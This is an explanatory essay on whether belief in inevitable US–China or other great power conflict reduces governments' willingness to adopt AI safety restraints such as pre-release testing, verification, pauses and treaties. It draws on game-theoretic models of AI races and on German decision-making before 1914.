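# How belief in inevitable great power conflict affects willingness to adopt AI safety restraints

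## What fatalism about great power conflict is and which AI safeguards it could affect

Fatalism about great power conflict is the belief that war or lasting hostile rivalry between the world's strongest states will happen whatever anyone does. People have believed this about Britain and Germany and about the United States and the Soviet Union, and today they believe it mostly about the United States and China. It matters for AI safety because most safety proposals involve a company or government slowing down, and a government that thinks conflict with its rival is unavoidable may feel that it cannot slow down.

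The argument is usually made in one sentence, such as "if we pause, they will not." *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game theory paper that disputes the argument, sets out a longer version. In this version, both states might be better off if both stopped work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. But each would gain by continuing while the other stopped, so neither will stop. Beliefs of this kind may make decision-makers less willing to test AI systems before release, invest in checking a rival's compliance and accept mutual limits. Or decision-makers may express these beliefs but refuse the safeguards for other reasons.

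### Three claims inside one sentence

"If we pause, they will not" can rest on any of three claims:

- War will come.
- The rival will race. It will build AI as fast as it can whatever we do on our own side.
- No agreement can hold. Any deal to limit AI will collapse, because one side or both will break it.

Someone can expect a great power war without believing that the rival is racing to build superintelligence or that an agreement is impossible. An American officer might think that the United States and China will one day fight over Taiwan, but also that Beijing is not trying to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The officer could also think an agreement is possible, because two enemies can both want to avoid losing control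 of their own AI systems.

A rival can also race when no war is expected, because its companies want the profits. A rival that would ignore a unilateral pause might still sign a treaty that bound both sides, since the treaty would relieve its fear of falling behind. The claim that a rival will race "whatever we do" is ambiguous about whether that includes offering a treaty. If it does, the claim implies that no cap on development can hold.

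*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* answers critics who doubt agreements. These critics need not think that anybody wants a war or a race, because two governments that would both prefer to stop can fail to do so when neither trusts the other to stop. A person might also doubt agreements because of the technology alone, since AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

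### Fatalism and pessimism

None of these claims is the same as thinking the bad outcome is likely. Suppose one official puts the chance of a US–China war at 70% if the two governments carry on as they are, and at 50% if they agree on limits. This forecast is gloomy, but it gives the official a strong reason to seek limits. A colleague puts the chance at 70% either way. Only the colleague is a fatalist, because fatalism is the belief that policy cannot change the odds. A person could therefore be fatalistic even about a 10% risk.

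The prominent Cold War political scientist Hans Morgenthau was a fatalist in this sense in 1979, when he concluded that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. In Scientific American's *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?*, the military historian and retired US Army colonel Peter Mansoor does not expect international war to end, but he says only that another world war might not happen and that he "wouldn't rule it out". He still opposes banning all nuclear weapons, arguing that nobody could know whether an opponent had secretly rebuilt them. So a person's refusal of mutual restraint doesn't show that they are fatalistic about war.

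Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but only to the extent that China would not catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). That position makes American restraint depend on what China does, which is nearly the opposite of saying that China's conduct is fixed.

### The safeguards at stake

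Restraint here means any step that gives up some speed or capability for safety. Four kinds come up again and again in AI policy:

- Testing before release costs a developer time and money, and it protects the public from dangerous abilities that nobody had noticed.
- Verification, the technical and legal means of checking that a rival keeps an agreement, costs money and some secrecy, and it protects each side from a partner who signs and then cheats.
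- A unilateral pause costs whoever pauses some of its lead, and it buys time to find faults before building the next system.
- Mutual limits, such as a treaty capping the most powerful systems, cost each side the freedom to go faster, and they protect both from a race that neither may want.

These safeguards differ greatly in how burdensome they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside audits and location checks on AI chips would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of the rules now under discussion. That is one blogger's rough figure. A full stop to development would plainly be far more burdensome, which is why most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme campaign group, primarily asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign.

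So each claim should reduce support for some safeguards but not others. Someone convinced that the rival will race has a good reason to refuse a unilateral pause but only a weak reason to refuse a cheap audit. Someone convinced that no agreement can hold has a reason to give up on treaties, and perhaps on the means of verifying them, but not to skip tests at home. A politician who uses one of these claims to reject all four safeguards may have other reasons for doing so.

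It is also less clear with AI than with nuclear weapons whose beliefs matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states competing over powerful AI might hold back, grants that American companies are currently the most motivated and able to build such systems, yet it aims most of its proposals at the US government. Recent events partly support that choice. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that a presidential order of June 2026 left companies to decide whether the government reviews their new models. But that same month, the White House used export control law to ban two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Although companies can restrain themselves, the government can compel them to do so, and only governments can make treaties.

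### How a false prediction can come true

Fatalism about great power conflict might lead people to give up safeguards, and acting on the belief might also bring about the conflict. The standard account of how this could happen is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948). It starts from a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton illustrates this with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to take out their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed.

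Under Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must be false at the start and must change what people do in a way that makes it come true. A rumour that an already insolvent bank will fail does not meet this definition, because the prediction was correct from the start and the bank would have failed without the rumour.

War is one of Merton's examples of a self-fulfilling prophecy, though he gives it only three sentences. Two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Their representatives grow apart, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and eventually "the anticipation of war helps create the actuality". Merton adds that the prophet will then point to events as proof of having been right. This makes the subject hard to study, because once war begins, a war that fatalism caused looks the same as one that fatalists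 correctly foresaw.

Merton's war passage is an illustration, with no historical case behind it. His evidence on banks is better. American bank suspensions averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits and passed other banking laws, they averaged 28. Merton concludes that the vicious circle breaks only when people abandon the belief that started it, and that telling them the belief is false does little by itself. Deposit insurance worked because it removed the reason to panic. The analogy is weaker for great powers, because no higher authority would compensate a state for its losses if its rival cheated. Verification might partly fill that role by giving early warning.

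In *"Inevitable" War*, published the following year, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1949) suggests that belief in an inevitable Third World War "may well be a factor in bringing on that catastrophe". His concern is wider than Merton's, because he also considers how each side expects the struggle to end. Soviet doctrine held that communism would inevitably triumph, while opinion in the liberal countries was divided and unsure. Lasswell wanted Western policy to change Soviet expectations as well as Western ones, so on his account it would not be enough for a government to give up its own fatalism.

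According to a footnote to Lasswell's opening, declaring peace inevitable can also lead to war, to the extent that it invites aggression. A government sure that its rival will never attack, or never cheat on a treaty, also treats the rival's conduct as fixed, and it too may stop taking precautions.

Predictions can also defeat themselves. Merton mentions such "suicidal" prophecies in a footnote and sets them aside, but Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, covers both kinds. One of his cases is the "clash of civilizations", the thesis that the main conflicts after the Cold War would run between cultures. He considered it self-negating at the time, but able to become self-fulfilling if the relevant people came to act on it. A forecast of war can likewise defeat itself by alarming leaders into preventing the war. This is a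 reason not to assume that such forecasts always push support for restraint in the same direction. The same evidence can support both "war will come" and "war will come unless we act", and the second may well increase support for restraint.

Houghton goes further than Merton and argues that some theories of international relations are not timelessly true or false, because whether they hold depends on how the actors respond to them. That may be right, but it makes the idea harder to test. Merton could say that the bank in his example was solvent before the rumour, but there is no comparable way to establish in advance whether two rival states were going to fight.

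### The security dilemma

States can arm against each other without fatalism through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel threatened and arm in turn. For example, one country might train an AI system to find weak points in its own power grid so that engineers can repair them. The same system could find weak points in a neighbour's grid. The neighbour cannot tell which use is intended, so it speeds up its own AI programme, which the first country takes as a sign of hostile plans. Both countries end up less safe, even though each wanted only to protect itself.

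Rendall and colleagues think AI could produce an especially intense version. Rivals cannot easily count AI systems or measure their abilities, so they may disagree about who is ahead. Each also has reason to fear coming second, because the first state to reach superintelligence might dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues therefore urge the United States to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. This advice depends on their reading of China's intentions, which outsiders can only partly check.

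Uncertainty drives the dilemma, but a government that is merely uncertain can still try to reassure its rival, for instance by opening the grid project to inspection. A fatalistic government sees no reason to try. It believes the rival will attack or race in any case, so inspection would reveal secrets without preventing either.

### What would show that the belief reduced restraint

It is hard to show that fatalism has reduced restraint, because other explanations predict much the same behaviour. One is self-interest. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the case for dropping AI safeguards to win the race survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Another is that decision-makers are right that the rival is racing and would keep racing. They may also doubt that AI is dangerous, which would be reason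 enough to refuse a slowdown whatever they believed about China. In September 2026, Donald Trump spoke both of keeping the lead over China and of critics "bringing up things that won't happen" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

Researchers could attribute a loss of restraint to fatalism itself if restraint fell as fatalism rose while interests, views of the danger and the rival's conduct stayed the same. They can create these conditions in an experiment by randomly assigning people different forecasts of conflict. History and current policy allow only rougher comparisons. Private papers that expressed the belief before the decision would be useful evidence because they were not written to persuade the public. Stronger evidence would be a disagreement among officials who had the same intelligence reports and the same stakes, in which those who thought conflict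 was unavoidable were less willing to accept restraint.

The best evidence of fatalism would be how people respond when a rival slows down or makes a credible offer. Someone who has read the rival accurately should change course, whereas a fatalist explains the offer away. It also helps to look at which rules people oppose. Someone who sincerely believes in the race should object mainly to rules that slow AI development, so a company that cites China to oppose a rule with no effect on its speed, such as one on privacy, is probably protecting its own interests.

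People can also sincerely hold beliefs that serve their interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also describes ideas that spread through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, including the idea that whoever reached human-level AI first would gain lasting dominance. Some of the people who adopted those ideas presumably believed them. Merton wrote of "self-hypnosis through one's own propaganda", and he described chiefs in the Trobriand Islands whose resentment of successful commoners was genuine and also protected the chiefs' privileges. Showing that a belief is convenient therefore does not show that it has no effect on what people do. To find that out, one would have to ask whether people kept acting on the belief after it stopped being convenient.

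The belief is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if fatalism made one government drop a safeguard when its rival was willing to hold back. Evidence of that willingness is usually in the rival's own archives.

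## How expecting conflict changes the value of restraint

Fatalism can reduce restraint only where a government would otherwise have had a reason to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to find out where that is. Imagine two rival states, each of which can either race ahead with AI or hold back. Each state faces four possible results, and game theorists give each one a letter:

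- T (temptation): it races while the other holds back.
- R (reward): both hold back.
- P (punishment): both race.
- S (sucker): it holds back alone.

Each letter also stands for a number, the payoff, which measures how much the state likes that result.

### Racing whatever the rival does

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the best result, followed by R, P and then S. Suppose these payoffs are 5, 3, 2 and 0. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 (T) by racing and 3 (R) by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 (P) by racing and 0 (S) by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

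If AI development were a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did. Someone certain that China will race and someone certain that China will hold back should then both recommend racing. Fatalism about conflict could not reduce restraint or be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the race would happen without it.

Someone who sees the AI race as a one-off prisoner's dilemma would want to race even if the rival were sure to stop, so "they will build it anyway" gives them no further reason to race. The rival's plans matter only if the two states will deal with each other again, or if a state would prefer joint restraint to winning the race.

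### The chance of war in repeated dealings

Governments usually deal with the same rivals year after year, so if a state cheats today, its rivals may punish it later. Suppose two states agree to hold back, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other racing. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Fearon (1998) uses it in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* to model how states keep agreements.

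Let d be the weight that a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement brings R every year, which adds up to R/(1−d). Cheating brings T this year and P in every later year, which adds up to T + dP/(1−d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The fraction is a state's gain from cheating for a year divided by the drop in its payoff once the rival finds out.

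Expecting war lowers the effective discount factor, d = b(1−h), where b is the ordinary yearly discount factor and h is the yearly chance of a war that ends the arrangement. Punishment that would come after the war does not deter a state, so a state that expects war soon has less to lose by cheating.

It also matters how long cheating goes unnoticed. If the rival needs L years to notice, the cheat collects T for L years instead of one, and the condition becomes

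d^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T=5, R=3 and P=2, the right-hand side is 2/3, or 0.667, and we set b to 0.95. If the chance of war is 3% a year, d is about 0.92. Restraint then survives a four-year detection lag, where d⁴ is 0.72, but just fails at five years, where d⁵ is 0.66. If the chance of war is 20% a year, d is 0.76, and restraint survives a one-year lag but fails at two years, where d² is 0.58.

A 20% yearly chance of war amounts to nearly a 90% chance within ten years. So even someone who thinks war is almost certain within a decade has a reason to keep an agreement if each side would notice cheating within a year. If each side would notice within three months, that reason would hold even at a yearly chance of war of almost 80%. A limit on something that satellites can see, such as a very large data centre, may therefore be worth keeping when a limit on secret software research is not.

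These calculations assume, as a fatalist would, that policy doesn't change h, the chance of war. The following example uses a two-year detection lag and the same payoffs, and counts everything after a war as worth nothing. A fatalist who puts the chance of war at 20% under any policy values keeping the agreement at 12.5 and cheating at 13.6, so the fatalist would cheat. A colleague agrees that the chance would be 20% without limits, but thinks it would be only 10% for as long as both sides appeared to comply. The colleague values keeping the agreement at 20.7 and cheating at 15.4, and so would keep it.

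Meeting the condition makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race from the start, both should race, however large d is. So someone could accept this arithmetic and still refuse an agreement because they expect the rival to cheat immediately.

### When arming decides the war

The condition also assumes that the result of a war does not depend on who armed beforehand. That is doubtful for AI, since the main military argument for racing is that the side with better AI would win.

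Suppose entering a war ahead of the rival is worth A more than entering it as equals. A state that cheats unnoticed then gains an average of b × h × A a year on top of T. Let A be 10, which is as much as five years of ordinary racing. At a 3% chance of war, this adds only about 0.3 to T, and restraint still holds with a four-year lag in detection. At 20%, it adds 1.9 and raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80. Since d is only 0.76, restraint now fails even with a one-year lag. For it to hold, each side would have to notice cheating within about ten months. Expecting war therefore weakens restraint more when arming decides the war, because it makes cheating more tempting as well as making later punishment matter less.

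Structural realists hold that states find it hard to cooperate because they care mostly about relative gains, meaning how they do compared with their rivals, while neoliberal institutionalists hold that states care mostly about absolute gains, meaning how well they do themselves. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that the two camps need not disagree about what states want. In his model, a state's concern for relative gains depends on the constraints it faces. An official who wants only prosperity at home will still mind a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack, and will mind them less if war seems remote. On this view, believing that war is inevitable can make a government act as if it cared about relative gains for their own sake.

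Fearon describes the relative gains problem as one of commitment. A state that grows stronger through an agreement cannot promise never to use that strength, so its partner may refuse an agreement that would benefit both or, in the extreme case, start a preventive war. But he finds little evidence that this fear explains the trade disputes other scholars had offered as examples. In those disputes, the United States, the European Community and Japan bargained hard for advantage but showed little sign of worrying about military threats. They were on friendly terms, though, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how the United States and China would bargain over AI.

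Powell's account may also be incomplete. In a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. If Grieco is right, a government that expects no war might still refuse to let a rival catch up, and reassuring it about war would not be enough to change its mind.

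### When both sides would rather hold back

In an assurance game, R is larger than T: a state would rather see both sides hold back than win the race. But P is still larger than S, so nobody wants to hold back alone. Let q be the chance, in one state's opinion, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth qR + (1−q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1−q)P. Holding back is at least as good if

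q ≥ (P−S)/((R−T)+(P−S))

P−S is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and R−T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back.

With R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0, the threshold for q is two thirds. A government that puts q at 0.7 expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. If q falls to 0.6, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. This small loss of trust reverses the decision even though the government's aims and its view of the dangers have not changed.

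Fatalism can be self-fulfilling in this game. If both governments put q at 0.6, both race, even though each would have held back if it had known that the other preferred to hold back.

The threshold falls if a government can notice a breach early and resume its own programme, because it then loses less by being the only one to hold back. Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half, so the government that put q at 0.6 should now hold back. Someone can therefore reasonably refuse a unilateral pause but accept a conditional one without becoming any more trusting.

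Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the leading project before it was finished. The leader might also lose control of a system able to defeat great powers' armies. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state should prefer mutual restraint even to a race it expected to win.

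Their illustrative payoffs are much more lopsided than the earlier ones. On the reading that fits their argument, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and a side that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, the formula implies that a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. This supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

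However, the payoffs are only an illustration, and the argument for them has a gap. A leader who expects to be among the few who control a superintelligence may not see concentrated power as a drawback. Leaders may also think their own engineers can solve the control problem, in which case T could be larger than R and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman reply that any real chance of disaster should make states prefer that nobody builds the system. That is plausible if the chance is large, but a government may not think it is.

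If a state is certain that its rival will race (q = 0), it should race too, however good joint restraint would be, because racing alongside the rival (P) is better than holding back alone (S). Greater benefits from joint restraint can persuade a state that thinks its rival will probably race, but persuading a state that is certain would require changing its belief or making it less harmful to hold back alone.

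Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman show how a rival's expected conduct can outweigh a known danger. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will build it, since 10% is less than 20%, even though it thinks China probably would not. If it put the chance that China would go ahead at 5%, the same government would hold back.

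### Models of an AI race

In models made specifically for AI, unlike in these games, a state can win the race and still suffer the disaster. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how cautious to be, and caution slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins, and its caution then determines the chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1−e if a competitor succeeds. Here e is "enmity", and at e=1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

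Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and skill and caution matter about equally. At the maximum enmity of 1, each team chooses half of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety, and the chance is zero. So enmity can cause a disaster even though neither team wants one. Fatalism about conflict probably raises enmity, because a rival's success is more frightening to a team that expects war.

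In the same example at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if every team knows everyone's capabilities, because close competitors then know they could win by being slightly less cautious. Governments that want to reassure each other need to show that they are keeping to an agreement, but showing exactly how advanced their systems are could make the race more dangerous.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (the May 2026 paper that disputes the argument for racing) builds on this model with two states and four quantities:

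- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Hostility between the states raises it.
- The cost of lost control, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states. At C=2, it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

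In the paper's model, each state either pauses or races. The model assumes that pausing is completely safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of experts, including one in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The figure is a reasonable guess, but the surveys do not establish it as the risk of racing in particular.

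Racing also makes a state more likely to win. With σ at 0.1, its chance of beating an equal rival that pauses rises from 50% to 82%. The state therefore has to weigh this advantage against a risk that falls on everyone, and its choice depends on how bad it thinks losing control of AI would be.

The paper divides the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Trust, each state should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, as in the assurance game. Its formulas give the following ranges of C when W=1 and σ=0.1:

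| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A state's expectations about its rival affect its best choice only in the Trust world. In the other three worlds, at least one state has the same best choice whatever its rival does, and the rival can work out its own best choice from that. The Trust world is largest when the two states are equal, and it disappears when one has a big lead. So distrust should do the most harm between close competitors, and a state far ahead should have less reason to use the excuse that its rival will not stop.

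The assurance game formula gives the amount of trust that states need in the Trust world. For two equal states with W=1 and σ=0.1, if C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 79% likely to pause. If C is 4, 31% is enough. Convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust.

Fatalism can also raise W, since being second is worse if the winner is an enemy. With C at 2, raising W from 0.7 to 1 increases the trust each state needs from 42% to 79%. Someone who comes to expect war may therefore need more trust before pausing, while having less of it. Equal states with C at 7 should both pause if W is 0.7, whatever each believes about the other. But if hostility raises W to 1, they move into the Trust world and might race.

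Analysts disagree about how large W is. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a superintelligence could find a rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, which would put W close to 1. They also note that Fearon, writing more recently, expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, and that other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. An official who accepts those doubts has less reason to race, even if sure that China will.

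Greater uncertainty about the technology also makes restraint easier, because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning when nobody knows what it takes to win. With σ at 0.1, two equal states with W=1 can pause safely, whatever each expects of the other, only if C is above about 8.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers that threshold to about 2.2.

Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone would presumably put C far above 9. Under these assumptions, that person should want their own country to pause even if China is certain to race. So in this model, certainty that China will race is not enough to justify racing. Someone who favors racing must also think that losing control would be only moderately bad, that the risk is much lower than 15%, or that pausing alone would do little to reduce it.

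The model leaves out a lot. The states choose only once, so the threat of later punishment plays no part, and the race ends as soon as one of them builds superintelligence. A state that "pauses" can still win, only more slowly and safely. A real moratorium might be less attractive to governments, since neither would get the benefits of a safe win. The same 15% also determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. If it were 5%, the Trust world for two equal states would run from 2.9 to 5.2, so the exact boundaries mean little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes the current room for a moratorium as limited. It does not model governments that disagree about how bad losing control would be, leaving that case for later work.

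### Why a long future can delay a deal

In the repeated game, expecting many more years of dealings made restraint easier to sustain. Political scientists call the weight of those expected dealings the shadow of the future. Fearon argues that a long shadow also makes agreements harder to reach. Two states will usually want different terms, and the longer they expect an agreement to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones.

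In his model, states first bargain over two deals, one better for each side, and each waits for the other to give in. Then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep the deal. In the bargaining stage, the average wait is inversely proportional to the rate at which leaders discount the future, so halving that rate doubles the wait. In one of his examples, each side values its preferred deal 20% more than the other deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. If neither gives in at the start, they take a year on average to agree. Adding a 20% yearly chance of war would raise the discount rate to roughly 30% and cut the average wait to four months.

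A government that expects war soon might therefore reach a deal faster but then have less reason to keep it. The effect on speed is less certain than the effect on cheating, because it depends on how the states bargain. Fearon acknowledges that when states can offer compromises, they agree at once in some models and still delay in others. His evidence from trade talks is suggestive but mixed. In the talks that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions just before the American delegation's authority to sign ran out, but two rounds later they let several such deadlines pass.

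In the same model, if both sides are fatalistic about agreements and think no deal would last, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to monitor a deal, sign something vague or not talk at all. A lack of serious talks on limiting AI would therefore be weak evidence that limits are impossible, because governments that wrongly thought so would not hold serious talks either. For the same reason, the agreements that states do negotiate are a biased sample, mostly covering things both sides already expected to be able to monitor, such as atmospheric nuclear tests.

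A government can also refuse limits because it is confident. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He did not want to give up America's bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of the arms race until the Soviet Union gave way, which implies that better Soviet terms might have produced a deal. Matthew Evangelista, whom Fearon cites, concluded instead that most American officials of the time preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. Neither reading requires American officials to have thought that the arms race was inevitable.

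## Acting before the balance shifts, as in Germany before 1914

A government that expects war may also expect to be weaker by the time it comes. Some German leaders thought so before 1914, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. War with our rivals is coming.
2. Our strength relative to theirs will fall.
3. We therefore have a better chance in a war now than in a war later.
4. Delay therefore helps the enemy, and so does any limit that holds us back while they catch up.

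A war that a state starts for these reasons is called a preventive war. Believing that war is inevitable is not enough reason to start one. Leaders who believe it but expect their state to grow stronger should want to postpone the war, and may welcome limits that give them more time. Leaders who expect decline but think peace could last have less reason to attack, though they may still fear what a stronger rival will demand.

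### Why a shifting balance can block a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But the commitment problem that Fearon describes can prevent that settlement, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 over all future years, and discount the future by 10% a year. The first three years are then worth 27.1 and all later years 72.9. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance in three years. Each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of whatever is still at stake.

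War today is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining state and 40 − 10 = 30 to its rival. A permanent 60–40 split would be better than war for both. But in three years the rival will need to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 20% of the remaining 72.9, or 14.6. Even if the rival gives up everything until then, waiting is worth only 27.1 + 14.6 = 41.7 to the declining state, so it does better to attack now.

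A deal is possible if the decline is smaller. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 55%, the later years are worth 32.8 to it, so its rival can make waiting as good as war by conceding 17.2 of the 27.1 available in the first three years. A fatalistic government would not look for this deal, because it thinks war will come in three years whatever anyone concedes. If it expects an even share until then, it values waiting at 13.6 + 32.8 = 46.4, so it prefers to fight now, which it values at 50. Fatalism therefore makes the most difference when the decline is modest, because a steep decline can lead to war even between governments that are not fatalistic.

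An agreement that froze the balance at 60% would remove the reason to attack, and the declining state should want it most. That state would still have reason to refuse if it expected the rival to cheat, or if the agreement didn't cover whatever was making the rival stronger.

### What German leaders said in private

The historian Wolfgang Mommsen called "inevitable war" a *topos*, or commonplace, of German thinking in the decade before 1914. According to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he believed both political and military leaders thought this way. But people can repeat a commonplace for years without acting on it, so records of particular decisions are better evidence of whether the belief affected policy.

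The best-known record is from 8 December 1912, during a crisis over Serbia's gains in the Balkans. Britain had just warned that it would help France if Germany attacked, and Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his senior naval officers and the chief of the army's general staff, Helmuth von Moltke. *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller's diary entry on the meeting, records Moltke as saying, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval building programme, preferred to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

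Tirpitz did not dispute that war was coming, at least in Müller's account. He wanted more time to prepare the navy, whereas Moltke thought the army's position would worsen with delay. Believing that war was coming was therefore compatible with opposite advice about whether to delay it.

Müller thought the meeting had "almost no results", and complained that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. Half a century later, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had in effect decided on war that day. In a debate over Fischer's evidence in *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg points out that six days after the meeting, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called the army's and navy's new proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press campaign for them. Almost all historians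 have since dropped the claim that Germany's leaders decided on war at the meeting.

The army did grow, however. A law of 1912 added about 29,000 men to its peacetime strength, and a law of 1913 added about 117,000 more, not counting officers and sergeants. The general staff had wanted a much larger increase, but the war ministry resisted, partly because it doubted it could find enough officers from the social class it trusted. France lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, and Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. Both countries were partly responding to Germany, so German rearmament contributed to the growth that Moltke feared. But Russia was also recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and would probably have expanded its army anyway.

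Germany's decline was partly its own choice. According to Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg summarises, Germany spent only 3.5% of its national income on defence even on the eve of the war. It could have afforded more, but its political institutions made the money hard to raise. Another historian, Stig Förster, is struck by how little Germany prepared for the long war that some of its generals expected. He argues that a government sure that war was coming should have stockpiled and planned for it, and that one that dreaded war should have tried much harder to avoid it. Germany did neither consistently. Either the belief in inevitable war was shallower than the talk suggests, or it was not enough to overcome quarrels about taxes and officers.

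On 12 May 1914, Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that any further delay would reduce their chances, according to the Austrian's record cited in *Moltke Calls for War Without Delay* (Sass, 2014). On 20 May, he shared a car from Potsdam to Berlin with the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow (the date is from LZT Thüringen, a German civic education agency). Moltke said that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. He urged a preventive war while there was still a reasonable chance of winning.

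Jagow disagreed with Moltke because he thought time favoured Germany, whose economy was growing quickly. The two men served the same government and knew about the same Russian programme, so their disagreement is some evidence that the forecast of decline had an effect by itself. But this was only one conversation, known mainly from Jagow's account. Mombauer (2016) thinks Moltke had more success with other decision-makers, who were influenced by his fears for Germany's future.

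Bethmann was slower to accept the argument. In March 1912 he had offered to resign over the naval race, writing that provoking a war when neither Germany's honour nor its vital interests were threatened would be "a sin against Germany's destiny". Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, notes that as late as June 1914 Bethmann still rejected a preventive strike because he thought it would bring down several monarchies. A month later, after a Serb nationalist had murdered the heir to the Austrian throne at Sarajevo, Bethmann told his assistant, Kurt Riezler, that "the future belongs to Russia", according to Riezler's diary. Bethmann thought Germany's position would become untenable once Russia finished its military railways in Poland.

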